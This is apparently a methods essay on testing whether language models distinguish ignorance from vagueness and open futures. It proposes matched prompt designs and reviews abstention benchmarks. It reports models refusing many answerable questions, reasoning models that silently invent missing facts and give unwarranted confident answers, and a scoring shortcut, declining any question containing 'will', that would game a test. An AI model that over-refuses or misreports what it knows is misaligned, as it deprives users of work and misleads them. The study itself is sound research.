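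People who think that predictions are already true or false face no puzzle, because for them, not knowing how an untossed coin will land is ordinary ignorance. Cariani and Santorio can say something similar. On their account, the credence of 1/3 concerns whether the actual future is one in which Cynthia wears the Warriors cap, even if it is indeterminate which future is actual.

Defenders of truth-value gaps have more to explain. MacFarlane points out that they don't have to accept "It is not the case that there will be a sea battle, but it is likely that there will be one", which sounds incoherent, because they say only that the prediction isn't true yet and don't assert its negation. That avoids a contradiction but doesn't answer Williams's argument, which applies to any claim that isn't now true. Williams says that a gap theorist who rejects the zero credences needs another account of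 how truth constrains credence. The gap theorist could measure the credence against the truth value the claim will have after the toss, as forecasters do. If that works, the coin really does differ from case C, where no later event will supply a truth value.

Todd accepts that the credence in a future contingent is 0. As MacFarlane reports the theory, Todd takes "It will probably rain" to mean that the world has a strong tendency to produce rain, not to express a credence that it will rain. MacFarlane objects that people easily understand "It's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", where "likely" seems to apply to the whole sentence in the ordinary way. A credence also need not match a tendency. Someone who suspects that a coin is biased, but has no idea which way, can still have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

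Williams also considers whether the gap theorist could defend the view by treating opinions about the future as a kind of fictional belief. Williams thinks this faces major obstacles, and concludes that if future contingents are indeterminate, their indeterminacy isn't a truth-value gap.

Testers should expect the answer 0.5 for "The coin will land heads". Most of these philosophers want to allow that answer, and even Todd can say that the coin has a 50% tendency to land heads. If a model answers 0, the tester should ask separately for the chance of heads before marking the answer wrong. A model that follows Todd will put that chance at 50%, and will also give 0 to "The coin will not land heads" and 1 to "It is not the case that the coin will land heads".

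### A coin already tossed and a coin not yet tossed

A natural way to isolate openness is to compare a coin that someone has tossed and hidden with a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Written carelessly, the pair also differs in tense, because one claim says that the coin landed heads and the other says that it will. A timetable avoids this:

> Schedule: a referee tosses a fair coin at 11:55, covers it with a cup at once, and lifts the cup at noon. Nobody looks under the cup before noon. The time is now 11:57. Claim: At noon the coin will show heads.

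The second version changes 11:55 to 11:59. Both claims use "will" and are about the same moment, but in the first version the coin is already under the cup.

The stated credence should be 0.5 in both versions, so it can't show whether a model has noticed the difference. Only follow-up questions can.

| Question | Toss at 11:55 | Toss at 11:59 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the coin will show heads? | 50% | 50% |
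| Could anyone find out now by lifting the cup? | Yes | No |
| Is it already settled which side will show? | Yes | No, if nothing yet determines the toss |
| Is the claim already true or false? | Yes | Philosophers disagree |

The question about lifting the cup is easy to score, but a model can answer it just by following the story. The question about whether the matter is settled tests openness more directly. The last question is useful for finding out which theory a model's answers fit, but for the 11:59 toss, no answer to it is simply wrong.

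Views of the future differ on whether an all-knowing being could know the result at 11:57, so it would be a mistake to ask that question. If one future is already marked as the actual one, such a being could see which. On Todd's view, it would expect neither heads nor tails. In a dialogue by MacFarlane, God declines to say whether a sea battle is coming and explains that "it isn't yet settled what I believe now".

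A second pair should use a chance other than one half, because a model may answer 50% whenever it is unsure. If the referee draws a counter from a bag of three red and seven blue ones, the credence in "The counter under the cup will be red" should be 30% whether or not the draw has happened.

### What determinism does to the label

Calling the 11:59 toss unsettled assumes that the laws of nature are not deterministic. Williams explains that if they are deterministic, the past and present facts allow only one continuation, and there is no particular reason to think the future open. The 11:59 toss would then be as settled at 11:57 as the 11:55 toss. MacFarlane leaves the question to science, and Todd assumes that determinism is false. A model that calls both tosses settled may therefore be answering consistently with determinism.

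A language model's credence in a claim about the future doesn't show whether the model treats the future as settled. As MacFarlane notes, even a strict determinist can sensibly have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads, since knowing that the result is fixed doesn't reveal what it is.

The simplest remedy is to state whether the outcome is already determined. A tester can add "Nothing that has happened by 11:57 determines how the coin will land" to the 11:59 version. A third version can say "The state of the world at 11:57 already determines how the coin will land, but nobody can work it out." A model should then answer that the result is settled and that nobody can find it out. The original pair can't test these two properties separately, because the hidden coin's result is both settled and discoverable, and the untossed coin's is neither. A tester who replaced the coin with a quantum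 device would still need to add these statements, because physicists disagree about whether quantum events are undetermined.

### Other reasons to hedge about the future

Many settled claims contain "will". Cariani and Santorio's example "John will be in London by now" is about the present, and "will" signals that the speaker is inferring where John is. A similar claim, such as "Dana will be on the team bus by now", is a good control for testing whether a model hedges whenever "will" appears. A future claim that a simple calculation settles also works, such as "A 40-minute practice that starts at 11:00 will end before noon".

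Unlike an invented coin toss, a real event may have an outcome that the model can access. If a game took place before the end of the model's training data, the model may have memorized the score, even if the prompt gives a date before the game. Using a later game avoids this, but a search tool or a document supplied with the question can still reveal the score. It is safest to collect the model's answers before the game starts.

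A claim about the future can also be vague. "Dana will play well tomorrow" combines an open future with a borderline case, because people may still disagree after the game about whether Dana played well. "Dana will score at least ten points tomorrow" removes the vagueness, but a model that has never heard of Dana doesn't know how often Dana scores at least ten points. Its hedge would reflect both openness and ignorance, as in case D. Stating the chance in the prompt, as in the fair coin example, removes the ignorance.

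### Twelve models and unpredictable prices

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested twelve frontier models on questions nobody can reliably answer in advance. Each model acted as an analyst's assistant, and a client asked whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. The model could give a probability, call a search tool that had no information about the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The 40 cases were evenly split between rises and falls, and all their dates fell after the models' training cutoffs.

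Aggarwal counted any answer that gave a probability as a commitment. The models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. When the panel was for a different asset, the rate was 3.5%.

A second experiment, with 24 other cases, tested whether the information in the panel mattered. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six indicators with values from another date, and still 36.8% when every number on the panel was false. Aggarwal sometimes describes the 24.5% condition as having no panel, but according to the method section it showed a price, a momentum indicator and trading volume. These rates are averages, and three Claude models account for most of the rise. Four models never committed, and three nearly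 always did.

It is debatable whether committing was a mistake. A model that answers "50%" to an unpredictable question has stated a sensible credence, yet Aggarwal's measure counts it as a commitment. Even with the full panel, the stated probabilities were on average only 7.7 points away from 50, compared with 4.7 for the bare question. If a commitment had to be at least 15 points away from 50, the rate with the full panel would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The main result is therefore about when models are willing to give a number, much more than how confident they are. Their numbers predicted prices slightly worse than a constant 50% would have, but there were only 40 cases and the models agreed with one another about 90% of the time, so a few unexpected price movements could explain the difference.

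When Aggarwal had the models first classify whether the outcome was knowable, they labelled it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time with the full panel, and after that verdict they committed in only 4 of 910 cases. A model can thus classify an outcome as unknowable when asked, even if its first answer doesn't show this. But the extra instruction also reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a placebo instruction of the same length, to be thorough and diligent, reduced it only to 47.6%. A tester using the coin pair should therefore ask for the credence and for the verdict on whether the matter is settled in separate conversations.

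Aggarwal repeated the experiment with cryptocurrency prices, sports results and rain, and added questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of the 864 answerable questions and made one error in 859 answers, so they could read the panels. On the unpredictable questions, the commitment rate again rose between the bare question and the fullest panel, from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrency, 4.2% to 36.8% for sports and 9.1% to 55.7% for rain. But the sports and rain sets have no recorded outcomes, and the rain panel included a forecast with some predictive value, so using it may have been reasonable. The study also has a single author.

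Aggarwal reports a flaw in these three sets, which is that every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable question did. A model could therefore get a perfect score by declining every question that contains "will", without understanding what is knowable. The twelve models didn't follow this rule, since they often committed to an answer on such questions. The flaw matters more for a small, 3-billion-parameter model that Aggarwal trained to decline unpredictable questions.

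Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions to test whether that model had merely learned to avoid the future tense. One set included answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. A second set included questions about something that had already happened but was hidden, such as whether a die that someone had rolled and covered showed a six. The trained model declined none of the answerable future questions and all of the unanswerable questions in the second set. When the prompt format left no room for reasoning, it declined only 20% to 28% of those unanswerable questions. Aggarwal did not run this check on the twelve frontier models.

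The check rules out a simple rule about tense, but it doesn't test for openness. It expects the model to decline questions about both the covered die and tomorrow's price, although the die has already landed. A model could pass without distinguishing a settled but hidden result from one that doesn't exist yet, which is what the coin pair tests. Many of the unanswerable questions also contained words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which could have prompted the model to decline. Such words appear in both versions of the coin pair, so they can't explain a difference between the answers.

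### When the next word is "heads"

Events with known chances can be used to check a readout as well as a model. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", told them to reply only with the result, and compared the probability of the reply with the real chance. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a next-word probability of about 1.0 instead of 0.5. Asking for a "fair" coin lowered this only to 0.998 for DeepSeek and 0.999 for GPT-4.1. For the die, both answered four every time, and GPT-4.1 gave that reply a probability of 0.92 even when the prompt specified a fair die, where the real chance is 0.17.

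Both models could still describe the correct odds, DeepSeek in the researchers' first trials and GPT-4.1 in follow-up conversations, so their next-word probabilities didn't show that they believed the coin was certain to land heads. The researchers had asked them to produce a result, and a model can give the same result every time while knowing that a real coin would not. Each version of a prompt had only five samples, and both models are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on either fact. A tester who uses the coin pair should ask how likely heads is and record the stated number. A tester who also wants next-word probabilities should ask whether the claim about the coin is true, and never ask the model to toss the coin.

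## Pairing each indeterminate claim with controls

The two coin prompts differ only in the time of the toss, so if a model answers them differently, the time is almost certainly the reason. Claims about "tall" need equally close controls, but these have to vary both whether the model has information about the player's height and whether that height makes the claim clear or borderline.

### A two-by-two design

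Cases A to D cover these combinations, but case B mentions two heights and case C only one. A shared template removes that difference. The squad listed earlier has no players of 171 or 199 cm, so the template uses 170 and 200:

> The eleven players in a squad have heights of 170, 173, 176, 179, 182, 185, 188, 191, 194, 197 and 200 cm. Dana is equally likely to be the 170 cm player or the 200 cm player. The team sheet gives no height for Dana. Claim: Dana is tall for this squad.

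This is case B. A tester produces the other cases by changing the lower height to 185 cm, stating Dana's height on the team sheet, or doing both.

| | Lower height is 170 cm | Lower height is 185 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Team sheet gives the lower height | Dana is clearly not tall | Case C |
| Team sheet gives no height | Case B | Case D |

If the team sheet gives 200 cm instead, the result is case A, which checks that the model can also say "tall".

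The prompts in the left column differ only in whether the model knows Dana's height, so comparing them isolates the effect of ignorance. The prompts in the top row differ only in Dana's height, so comparing them isolates the effect of borderline status. Cases B and C differ in both ways, so if a model answers them differently, either feature could be the cause.

Case D is an imperfect fourth cell, because Dana is borderline only if Dana's height turns out to be 185 cm. A tester can add a case E, in which Dana is either the 182 cm player or the 188 cm player. If the human judges call both heights borderline, Dana is borderline either way.

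This design, the scoring scheme below, and the use of all three interventions on language models are new proposals. Nobody appears to have run an experiment with this design yet. The predicted answers come from theories of vagueness, not from earlier experiments.

### Why the prompts must match

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's results are hard to interpret because their sentences weren't matched. The models they tested rated the claim that John is tall as much less indeterminate (0.345) than the claim about the number of stars (0.865). The models may distinguish ignorance from vagueness, but the gap could also come from the difference in topic, since one sentence is about astronomy and the other about a man's height. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown their five sentences to be representative.

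A change of topic alone can change a model's answers. For mixed groups, the models tested by Nakshbandi and colleagues accepted 23% of sentences about actions, such as "The dogs barked", but only 2% of sentences like "The hearts were red", although both kinds have the same truth-value gap. The researchers suggest that people often report events such as barking without implying that every member of the group took part.

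Their test also avoids repeating words from the claim in the description, so that a model can't succeed by matching words. Descriptions of uniform groups use "every one of them" instead of "all", and the template says "have heights of" instead of "are 170 cm tall".

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of prompts in which changing one number makes the question answerable. In one prompt, a ledger gives an opening balance of 4,200 pounds and an equally authoritative statement gives 3,900. In the control, both give 4,200, so the model can calculate the interest. These pairs are worth copying, although the paper's categories don't separate vagueness from ambiguity.

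Length can also confound the comparison, especially when a readout uses the model's written reasoning. Braun and colleagues note that incorrect answers are often longer, so a score can predict errors just by tracking length. To control for this, they also compared scores among responses of similar length. The two versions of the team-sheet sentence are almost the same length, but a model may still write more about a player of 185 cm than about one of 200 cm.

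### Two sources of varying answers

A model may say "tall" in half of its answers because the word has no objective standard or because the height is hard to estimate. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, gives an example of each reason. People looking at the same object in the same light can disagree about whether it is red, partly because there is no objective standard for what counts as red. They can also disagree about whether a stadium contains at least a certain number of people, because crowds are hard to estimate.

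Halpern's model separates the objective state of the world from each person's subjective state, which includes their perceptions and the cut-off they apply. The number of people in the stadium settles the claim about the crowd for everyone, but the objective facts about a reddish object may not settle whether it is red. Someone who knows all those facts can still answer differently on two occasions if their cut-off shifts.

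Case B resembles the crowd and case C resembles the reddish object, so a measurement should make the answers agree in case B but may leave them divided in case C.

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, explain why a single middle value can't distinguish borderline claims from unknown ones. In their example, Paul is borderline tall, and it is unknown whether George is single. Three-valued logic can assign ½ to both "Paul is tall" and "George is single", although only the second involves missing information.

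Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs*, use two measures instead. They represent a belief by three probabilities, that the claim is true, borderline or false. The belief's vagueness is the probability of "borderline". Its uncertainty is the entropy of the three probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

This is 0 when one verdict is certain, and 1 when two verdicts are equally likely. The measures were meant for simulated agents that try to reach agreement, but they also describe the ideal answers about Dana:

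| Case | True | Borderline | False | Vagueness | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cases B and C, which can both produce the answer "50%", are opposites on these measures. Case E has no uncertainty even though Dana's height is unknown, because the entropy is calculated over the verdicts, not the heights. A model that always gives each verdict a probability of one third would have a vagueness of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 1.58 in every case. Epistemicists don't accept "borderline" as a third truth value, but they can use the same numbers if they read "borderline" as "unknowable".

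### Supplying the missing height

The interventions need a definition of hedging that works for most theories of credence. Suppose a model hedges if its credences in "tall" and "not tall" are both below 0.9. In case C, the epistemicist's credences of 0.5 and 0.5 then count as a hedge, and so do Field's credences of 0 and 0. Williams's view is an exception because it requires a credence of 1 or 0 in that case.

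The simplest intervention is to add a measurement to the prompt. Adding "The coach measures Dana at 200 cm" to case B should remove the hedge, while adding "The coach measures Dana at 185 cm" to case C should not. The sentence adds no new information in case C, but it is still needed as a control because a model might become more confident whenever it reads that someone took a measurement.

In case D, a measurement of 200 cm should remove the hedge, while one of 185 cm should leave a hedge due only to the unclear boundary. In case E, neither possible measurement should remove the hedge.

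A model might also keep hedging at 185 cm because it doubts the measurement. The tester can check this by replacing the claim with "Dana's height is over 190 cm". A model that trusts the coach should now answer "no".

### Stipulating a cut-off

The next intervention adds "For this question, 'tall' means over 190 cm." In case C, Dana is now clearly not tall, so the hedge should disappear. In case B, the model still doesn't know whether Dana is 170 or 200 cm, so the hedge should remain.

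| | Nothing added | Measurement | Cut-off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Hedge | No hedge | Hedge | No hedge |
| Case C | Hedge | Hedge | No hedge | No hedge |

The cut-off turns case D into a case like B, because a player of 200 cm is tall under the rule and one of 185 cm is not. An epistemicist's credence in "tall" should therefore fall from 0.75 to 0.5. On Field's view, the credence in "tall" should stay at 0.5 and the credence in "not tall" should rise from 0 to 0.5.

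A tester should also try a cut-off of 180 cm, which makes Dana tall in case C. On Field's account, credence that Dana is tall in case C is 0 both before and after the 190 cm rule, but the 180 cm rule should raise it to 1. Using both rules also catches a model that answers "not tall" whenever it sees a definition.

Passing this test doesn't show that the model recognised an unclear boundary, because it may just be following an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word from 18% to 2%. The boundary between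 "letter" and "mouse" is already clear, so a model can follow a redefinition even when there is nothing to make precise.

Adding one sentence could undo the instruction. When the prompt redefined "letter" as "mouse" and then used "mouse" in its ordinary sense, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had little effect without the redefinition. The study covers only one fairly small model, but it suggests putting the cut-off immediately before the claim and not using "tall" in between. Otherwise, a hedge that persists in case C might only mean that the model has dropped the rule.

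Epistemicists and supervaluationists predict the same answers here but explain them differently. A supervaluationist can say that the rule selects one of several acceptable cut-offs. An epistemicist says that the rule replaces the ordinary meaning of "tall", whose unknown cut-off stays the same. The test can't show which explanation is right, but both sides should expect the model to hedge again if the tester then asks whether Dana is tall in the ordinary sense.

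A claim that depends on a precise rule the model doesn't know would produce the same hedging pattern as case C. Suppose a league has published a minimum height for its "K class", but the prompt doesn't give it. If Dana is 185 cm, a second measurement won't show whether Dana qualifies, but the league's rule will. The tester can include this claim as a control and ask whether anyone could look up the cut-off, which is possible for the K class but not for "tall".

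### Telling the model that Dana is borderline

The last intervention supplies no height and no cut-off. It is based on a point in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* (Lawry, 2015) that we learn something about Ethel's height if we learn that she is borderline short, but not if we learn only that it is unknown whether she is short.

For the squad, the prompt says that Dana is equally likely to be any of the eleven players. Suppose the human judges call 182, 185 and 188 cm borderline and no other heights. When the model learns that Dana is borderline, the probability of each of those heights should become

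P(height | borderline) = P(height and borderline) / P(borderline) = (1/11) / (3/11) = 1/3

The average height is 185 cm before and after, so asking for a best guess would reveal nothing. The tester should ask how likely it is that Dana is between 180 and 190 cm. The answer should rise from 3/11, or about 27%, to 100%. If the tester instead tells the model that nobody knows whether Dana is tall, the answer should stay at 27%.

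The tester can also weight each height by its soft label. With labels of 0.9 for 185 cm and 0.4 for 191 cm, a model that learns Dana is borderline should treat 185 cm as 2.25 times as likely as 191 cm. A model may draw the borderline region a little wider than the judges do, so whether the estimate narrows matters more than the exact percentage.

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) had models estimate the threshold above which someone counts as "strong", and found that their estimates were often similar to people's.

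The prompt should give an ordinary reason for the ignorance, such as "Nobody has seen or measured Dana, so nobody knows whether Dana is tall." Otherwise, the statement could itself be evidence about Dana's height. If people who know Dana's exact height still don't know whether Dana is tall, then Dana must be near the middle of the range, and the estimate should narrow after all. Even people who had only seen Dana would normally recognise a player of 200 cm as tall.

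A model could also pass by treating "borderline" as a synonym for "near the middle". In *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, Crosscombe and Lawry (2016) restrict their version of the approach to claims that can have borderline cases, which excludes claims with an exact cutoff, such as "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall". Passing shows that a model treats "borderline" and "unknown" differently, but not that it represents borderline claims as lacking a truth value.

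### What a model could score without understanding

A badly chosen mix of items can let a model score well by following a simple rule. In Aggarwal's data, a model would have earned a perfect score by declining every question containing "will". Hedging on every claim containing "tall" would work equally well here if those claims, and no others, called for hedging.

Eight items per squad are enough to expose the most obvious habits. The first seven use the claim "Dana is tall for this squad", and the last uses "Dana's height is over 186 cm". The last three columns show how three fixed strategies would perform. The third strategy treats "tall" as having a sharp cut-off, such as the squad's average, but follows any stipulated rule.

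| What the prompt gives | Correct response | Always hedge | Hedge at "tall" | Hedge only if the height is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cm | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 170 cm | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 170 or 200 cm | Hedge | Right | Right | Right |
| 185 cm | Hedge | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 185 cm; "tall" means over 190 cm | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 185 cm; "tall" means over 180 cm | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
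| 170 or 200 cm; "tall" means over 190 cm | Hedge | Right | Right | Right |
| 170 or 200 cm; precise claim | Hedge | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Score | | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A model that always answers "50%" gets half of the items right, and so does one that always answers "neither", if "neither" counts as a hedge. Arguably it shouldn't count when the height is missing, because the claim is then true or false and the model only lacks the information to tell which. Under that rule, always answering "neither" gets 1 of 8 right.

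Average accuracy is a poor metric because the strategy in the last column gets 88% of the items right without identifying any borderline cases. Similarly, Gemma 2 correctly answered "Neither" to 84% of Nakshbandi and colleagues' positive sentences about mixed groups, but it got both the positive sentence and its negation right in only 15% of scenarios.

The main score should therefore be the share of squads for which a model gets all eight items right. Every strategy in the table scores 0% on this measure. A model that chose "yes", "no" or a hedge at random would pass about one squad in 6,561. The tester can also require the right response to both statements in the borderline test. A model whose estimate never changes fails when it learns that Dana is borderline, and one that narrows its estimate whenever it reads "tall" fails when it learns only that nobody knows.

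Occasional errors also lower such a strict score sharply. A model that gets each item right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of eight-item squads (0.95⁸). Testers should also report accuracy for each type of item, to show which types cause the failures.

A short program could still pass all eight items by hedging whenever the given height is near the middle of the list or whenever the possible heights lie on both sides of the cut-off. Using squads with unevenly spread heights and other vague predicates makes this harder, but people would have to judge which of the new cases are borderline.

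## Choosing the question and the answer options

In the eight-item test, "50%", "unknown" and "neither" can all count as hedges. The hedge a model gives depends partly on the answers the prompt allows, and some formats make cases B and C look the same no matter how well the model distinguishes them.

| Format | Sensible answer in case B (170 or 200 cm) | Sensible answer in case C (185 cm) | What the format hides |
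|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | A guess | A guess | Whether the model is hedging at all |
| True, false or unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Whether there is anything to know |
| True, false or neither | No suitable option | Neither | Ignorance |
| One number | 50% | 50%, or 0% on Field's theory | The reason for the number |
| A range | 50% | 50%, or 0% to 100% | The reason for the range |
| Is there a fact of the matter? If so, how likely is it? | Yes; 50% | No | Whether the first question suggested the answer |

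An epistemicist would disagree with two entries for case C. On that view, "neither" is false, and the two questions have the same answers as in case B.

A forced choice can also lead a model to invent missing facts. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed the background from multiple-choice maths problems. One resulting question was how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, with neither the ladder's length nor any other speed given. The reasoning model s1.1 identified the missing length, tried several values, and gave 6√2 metres per second as its final answer, with no sign of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating this in their answers.

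Asking for a range instead of a single number fits Bowen's view, which allows a range from 0 to 1 in case C. But a wide range can express ignorance too, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for the chance of rain. A range also misrepresents Williams's view, on which the credence in case C is either 0 or 1 and nothing in between.

### Why "unknown" and "neither" are separate options

"Unknown" suggests that the claim has a truth value that the model doesn't know, while "neither" means that it has none. If a tester offers only "unknown", a model that recognises 185 cm as borderline has to choose it anyway, and the tester can't tell it from a model that thinks a measurement is missing. If the tester offers only "neither", the model has no good answer in case B. Dana is either plainly tall or plainly not, so "neither" is false, but a model that picks "true" or "false" is guessing. Nakshbandi and colleagues could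 leave out "unknown" because their scenarios stated every relevant fact, but a test that includes case B has to offer it.

Offering both options creates a different risk. The list shows which answers the tester considers possible, so a model that has difficulty with a question may choose "neither" because it is listed, without having detected any indeterminacy in the claim.

### When the extra option produces the answer

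Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this with 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and a hypothesis that the facts either proved or disproved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered the problems once with the options "True" and "False", and once with "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in one of the two datasets) as a third option. The third option was therefore always wrong.

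Adding the option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The worst result was for GPT-5.4-nano on the dataset with longer proofs, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. On questions that already had four options, such as medical exam questions, the same change cut accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The exact word mattered little. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had about the same effect as "Unknown", and the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. That goes too far, because the instructions still asked whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could easily work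 out what "Triangular" stood for. A better test would use instructions that mention only "true" and "false".

The result for the synonyms is more relevant to vagueness. The models chose "I don't know", which describes the model, about as often as "Indeterminate", which describes the problem. A tester therefore can't assume that a model picked either label because of what it means.

Ling and colleagues then returned to the problems on which the models had abstained and made them choose "True" or "False". They got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the share *k* that it knows is given by

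k + (1 − k) × 0.5 = 0.66

so *k* is 0.32. On this estimate, about a third of the abstentions hid an answer that the model could give, and the rest reflected real inability. Even a third may be too high, because the follow-up prompt gave the models a second attempt, urged them to be careful and told them that the problem "can be reasoned out".

In a separate follow-up, the models had to explain why they had abstained by choosing either that the problem was too difficult and they had given up, or that it was objectively unanswerable. They chose "objectively unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it looks, because the first prompt had offered "Unknown" as the label for "undetermined". A model that chose "Unknown" had already classified the facts as insufficient, and its follow-up answer repeated that classification.

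In one example of this mistake, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential" when it had two options. With "Unknown" available, it found no single fact that stated one of the steps it needed, and concluded that the hypothesis could not be derived, although it had only failed to find a proof.

Some abstentions were more defensible. In another example, GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain" to the claim that Jack is an iPhone. The facts imply that Jack is human and also state that he is "either a human or a phone". The dataset labels the claim false, but this follows only if nobody can be both a human and a phone.

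### What causes the abstentions

Random variation explains little of the effect. When Ling and colleagues ran each abstained problem three more times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of them. Moving the "Unknown" option within the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Longer proofs led to more abstention, though the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

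Abstention also depends on training and model size. Among small models in Google's Gemma family, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained more than the base versions. This gap mostly disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the largest frontier models. The three commercial models in the study are all lightweight versions. They ran on a partner company's servers, and the researchers warn that they perform very differently from the public versions.

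Ling and colleagues argue that the models reach the right answer and then override it at the last moment. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. But a separate classifier found the correct conclusion in the reasoning behind 40.6% of the abstentions and the opposite conclusion in 37.4%. This nearly even split gives little sign that the models had worked out the answer.

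"Unknown" still carried some information. On 600 further problems that the facts really did leave open, the models chose it 85.1% of the time. If open and settled problems were equally common, the share of "Unknown" answers that were correct would be

85.1 / (85.1 + 34.5) = 71%

When a model reports that a claim is indeterminate, it may have recognised a borderline case, failed to work something out, or chosen that option only because it was offered. In the squad example, the tester should offer the same options when Dana is 200 cm tall, and for the precise claim "Dana's height is over 186 cm". If the model also answers "neither" in these cases, its "neither" at 185 cm is weak evidence that it recognised a borderline case.

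Models don't always choose an option they are offered. The small models that Nakshbandi and colleagues tested rarely answered "Neither" to both sentences about a mixed group, even though it was listed and was the intended answer. A tester needs to measure how the options affect answers for each kind of claim.

### How abstention benchmarks label these questions

Existing abstention benchmarks mostly test whether a model declines to give a definite answer, and less often why. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, labels each question by whether the model should abstain, and groups the questions into six scenarios, such as "Answer Unknown", "Subjective" and "Underspecified Context". *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also tests the model's reason for abstaining. It alters answerable questions so that the given text no longer answers them, and the model must refuse with a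 code for the reason.

| Question | AbstentionBench | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact, as in case B | Underspecified Context | Missing information |
| An unsolved scientific problem | Answer Unknown | No separate code |
| A future event | Answer Unknown | Nonfactual |
| A matter of opinion | Subjective | Nonfactual |
| A borderline case of a vague word | No separate category | No separate code |

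Neither scheme separates ignorance from indeterminacy. AbstentionBench defines "Answer Unknown" questions as those that would stay unanswerable even if the user gave more details. That includes both an unsolved maths problem, which may have a definite answer, and case C. For subjective questions, such as who is the most innovative living inventor, a response passes if it says either that there is no single objective answer or that the answer is not known. A model can therefore treat a matter of taste as a hidden fact and still pass. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of counterfactual questions because it was unclear whether a model should abstain on them.

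In RefusalBench, the "nonfactual" code covers opinions, predictions, hypothetical questions and moral judgments. A model would use it both for "Which painting is more beautiful?" and for a forecast, although a later event could settle the forecast. A tester adding case C would probably have to label it "ambiguous", which confuses having an unclear boundary with having several meanings.

AbstentionBench scores a model by the share of questions needing abstention on which it abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average score, 71%, while GPT-4o scored 69% and the reasoning model s1.1 only 43%. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Most models did best on questions with unknown answers and worse on subjective ones. A small Llama model judged the responses, and its prompt included the correct label, which could have influenced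 its verdicts. It agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample.

A system prompt that described when to abstain raised the scores. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend it as a practical aid but doubt that it improves the underlying reasoning. Such a prompt, like an extra answer option, shows the model which response the tester wants.

In RefusalBench, the best model with a single document gave the right code for 73.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the best with several documents did so for 47.4%. Detecting a problem and identifying it were separate skills. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy at naming the reason was 54.1%. With single documents, "information missing" made up 25% of all the models' predictions, and they often chose it for ambiguous questions. A model that does this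 could easily label case C a missing measurement.

The models in both benchmarks date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Even with newer models, the benchmarks' categories would still merge the two kinds of uncertainty.

### "Probably" and "sort of"

A tester can avoid the influence of fixed options by letting the model answer in its own words. English has different hedges for ignorance and indeterminacy. "Dana is probably tall" suits someone who has some evidence about Dana's height but hasn't seen the measurement. "Dana is sort of tall" suits someone who knows the height and considers it borderline.

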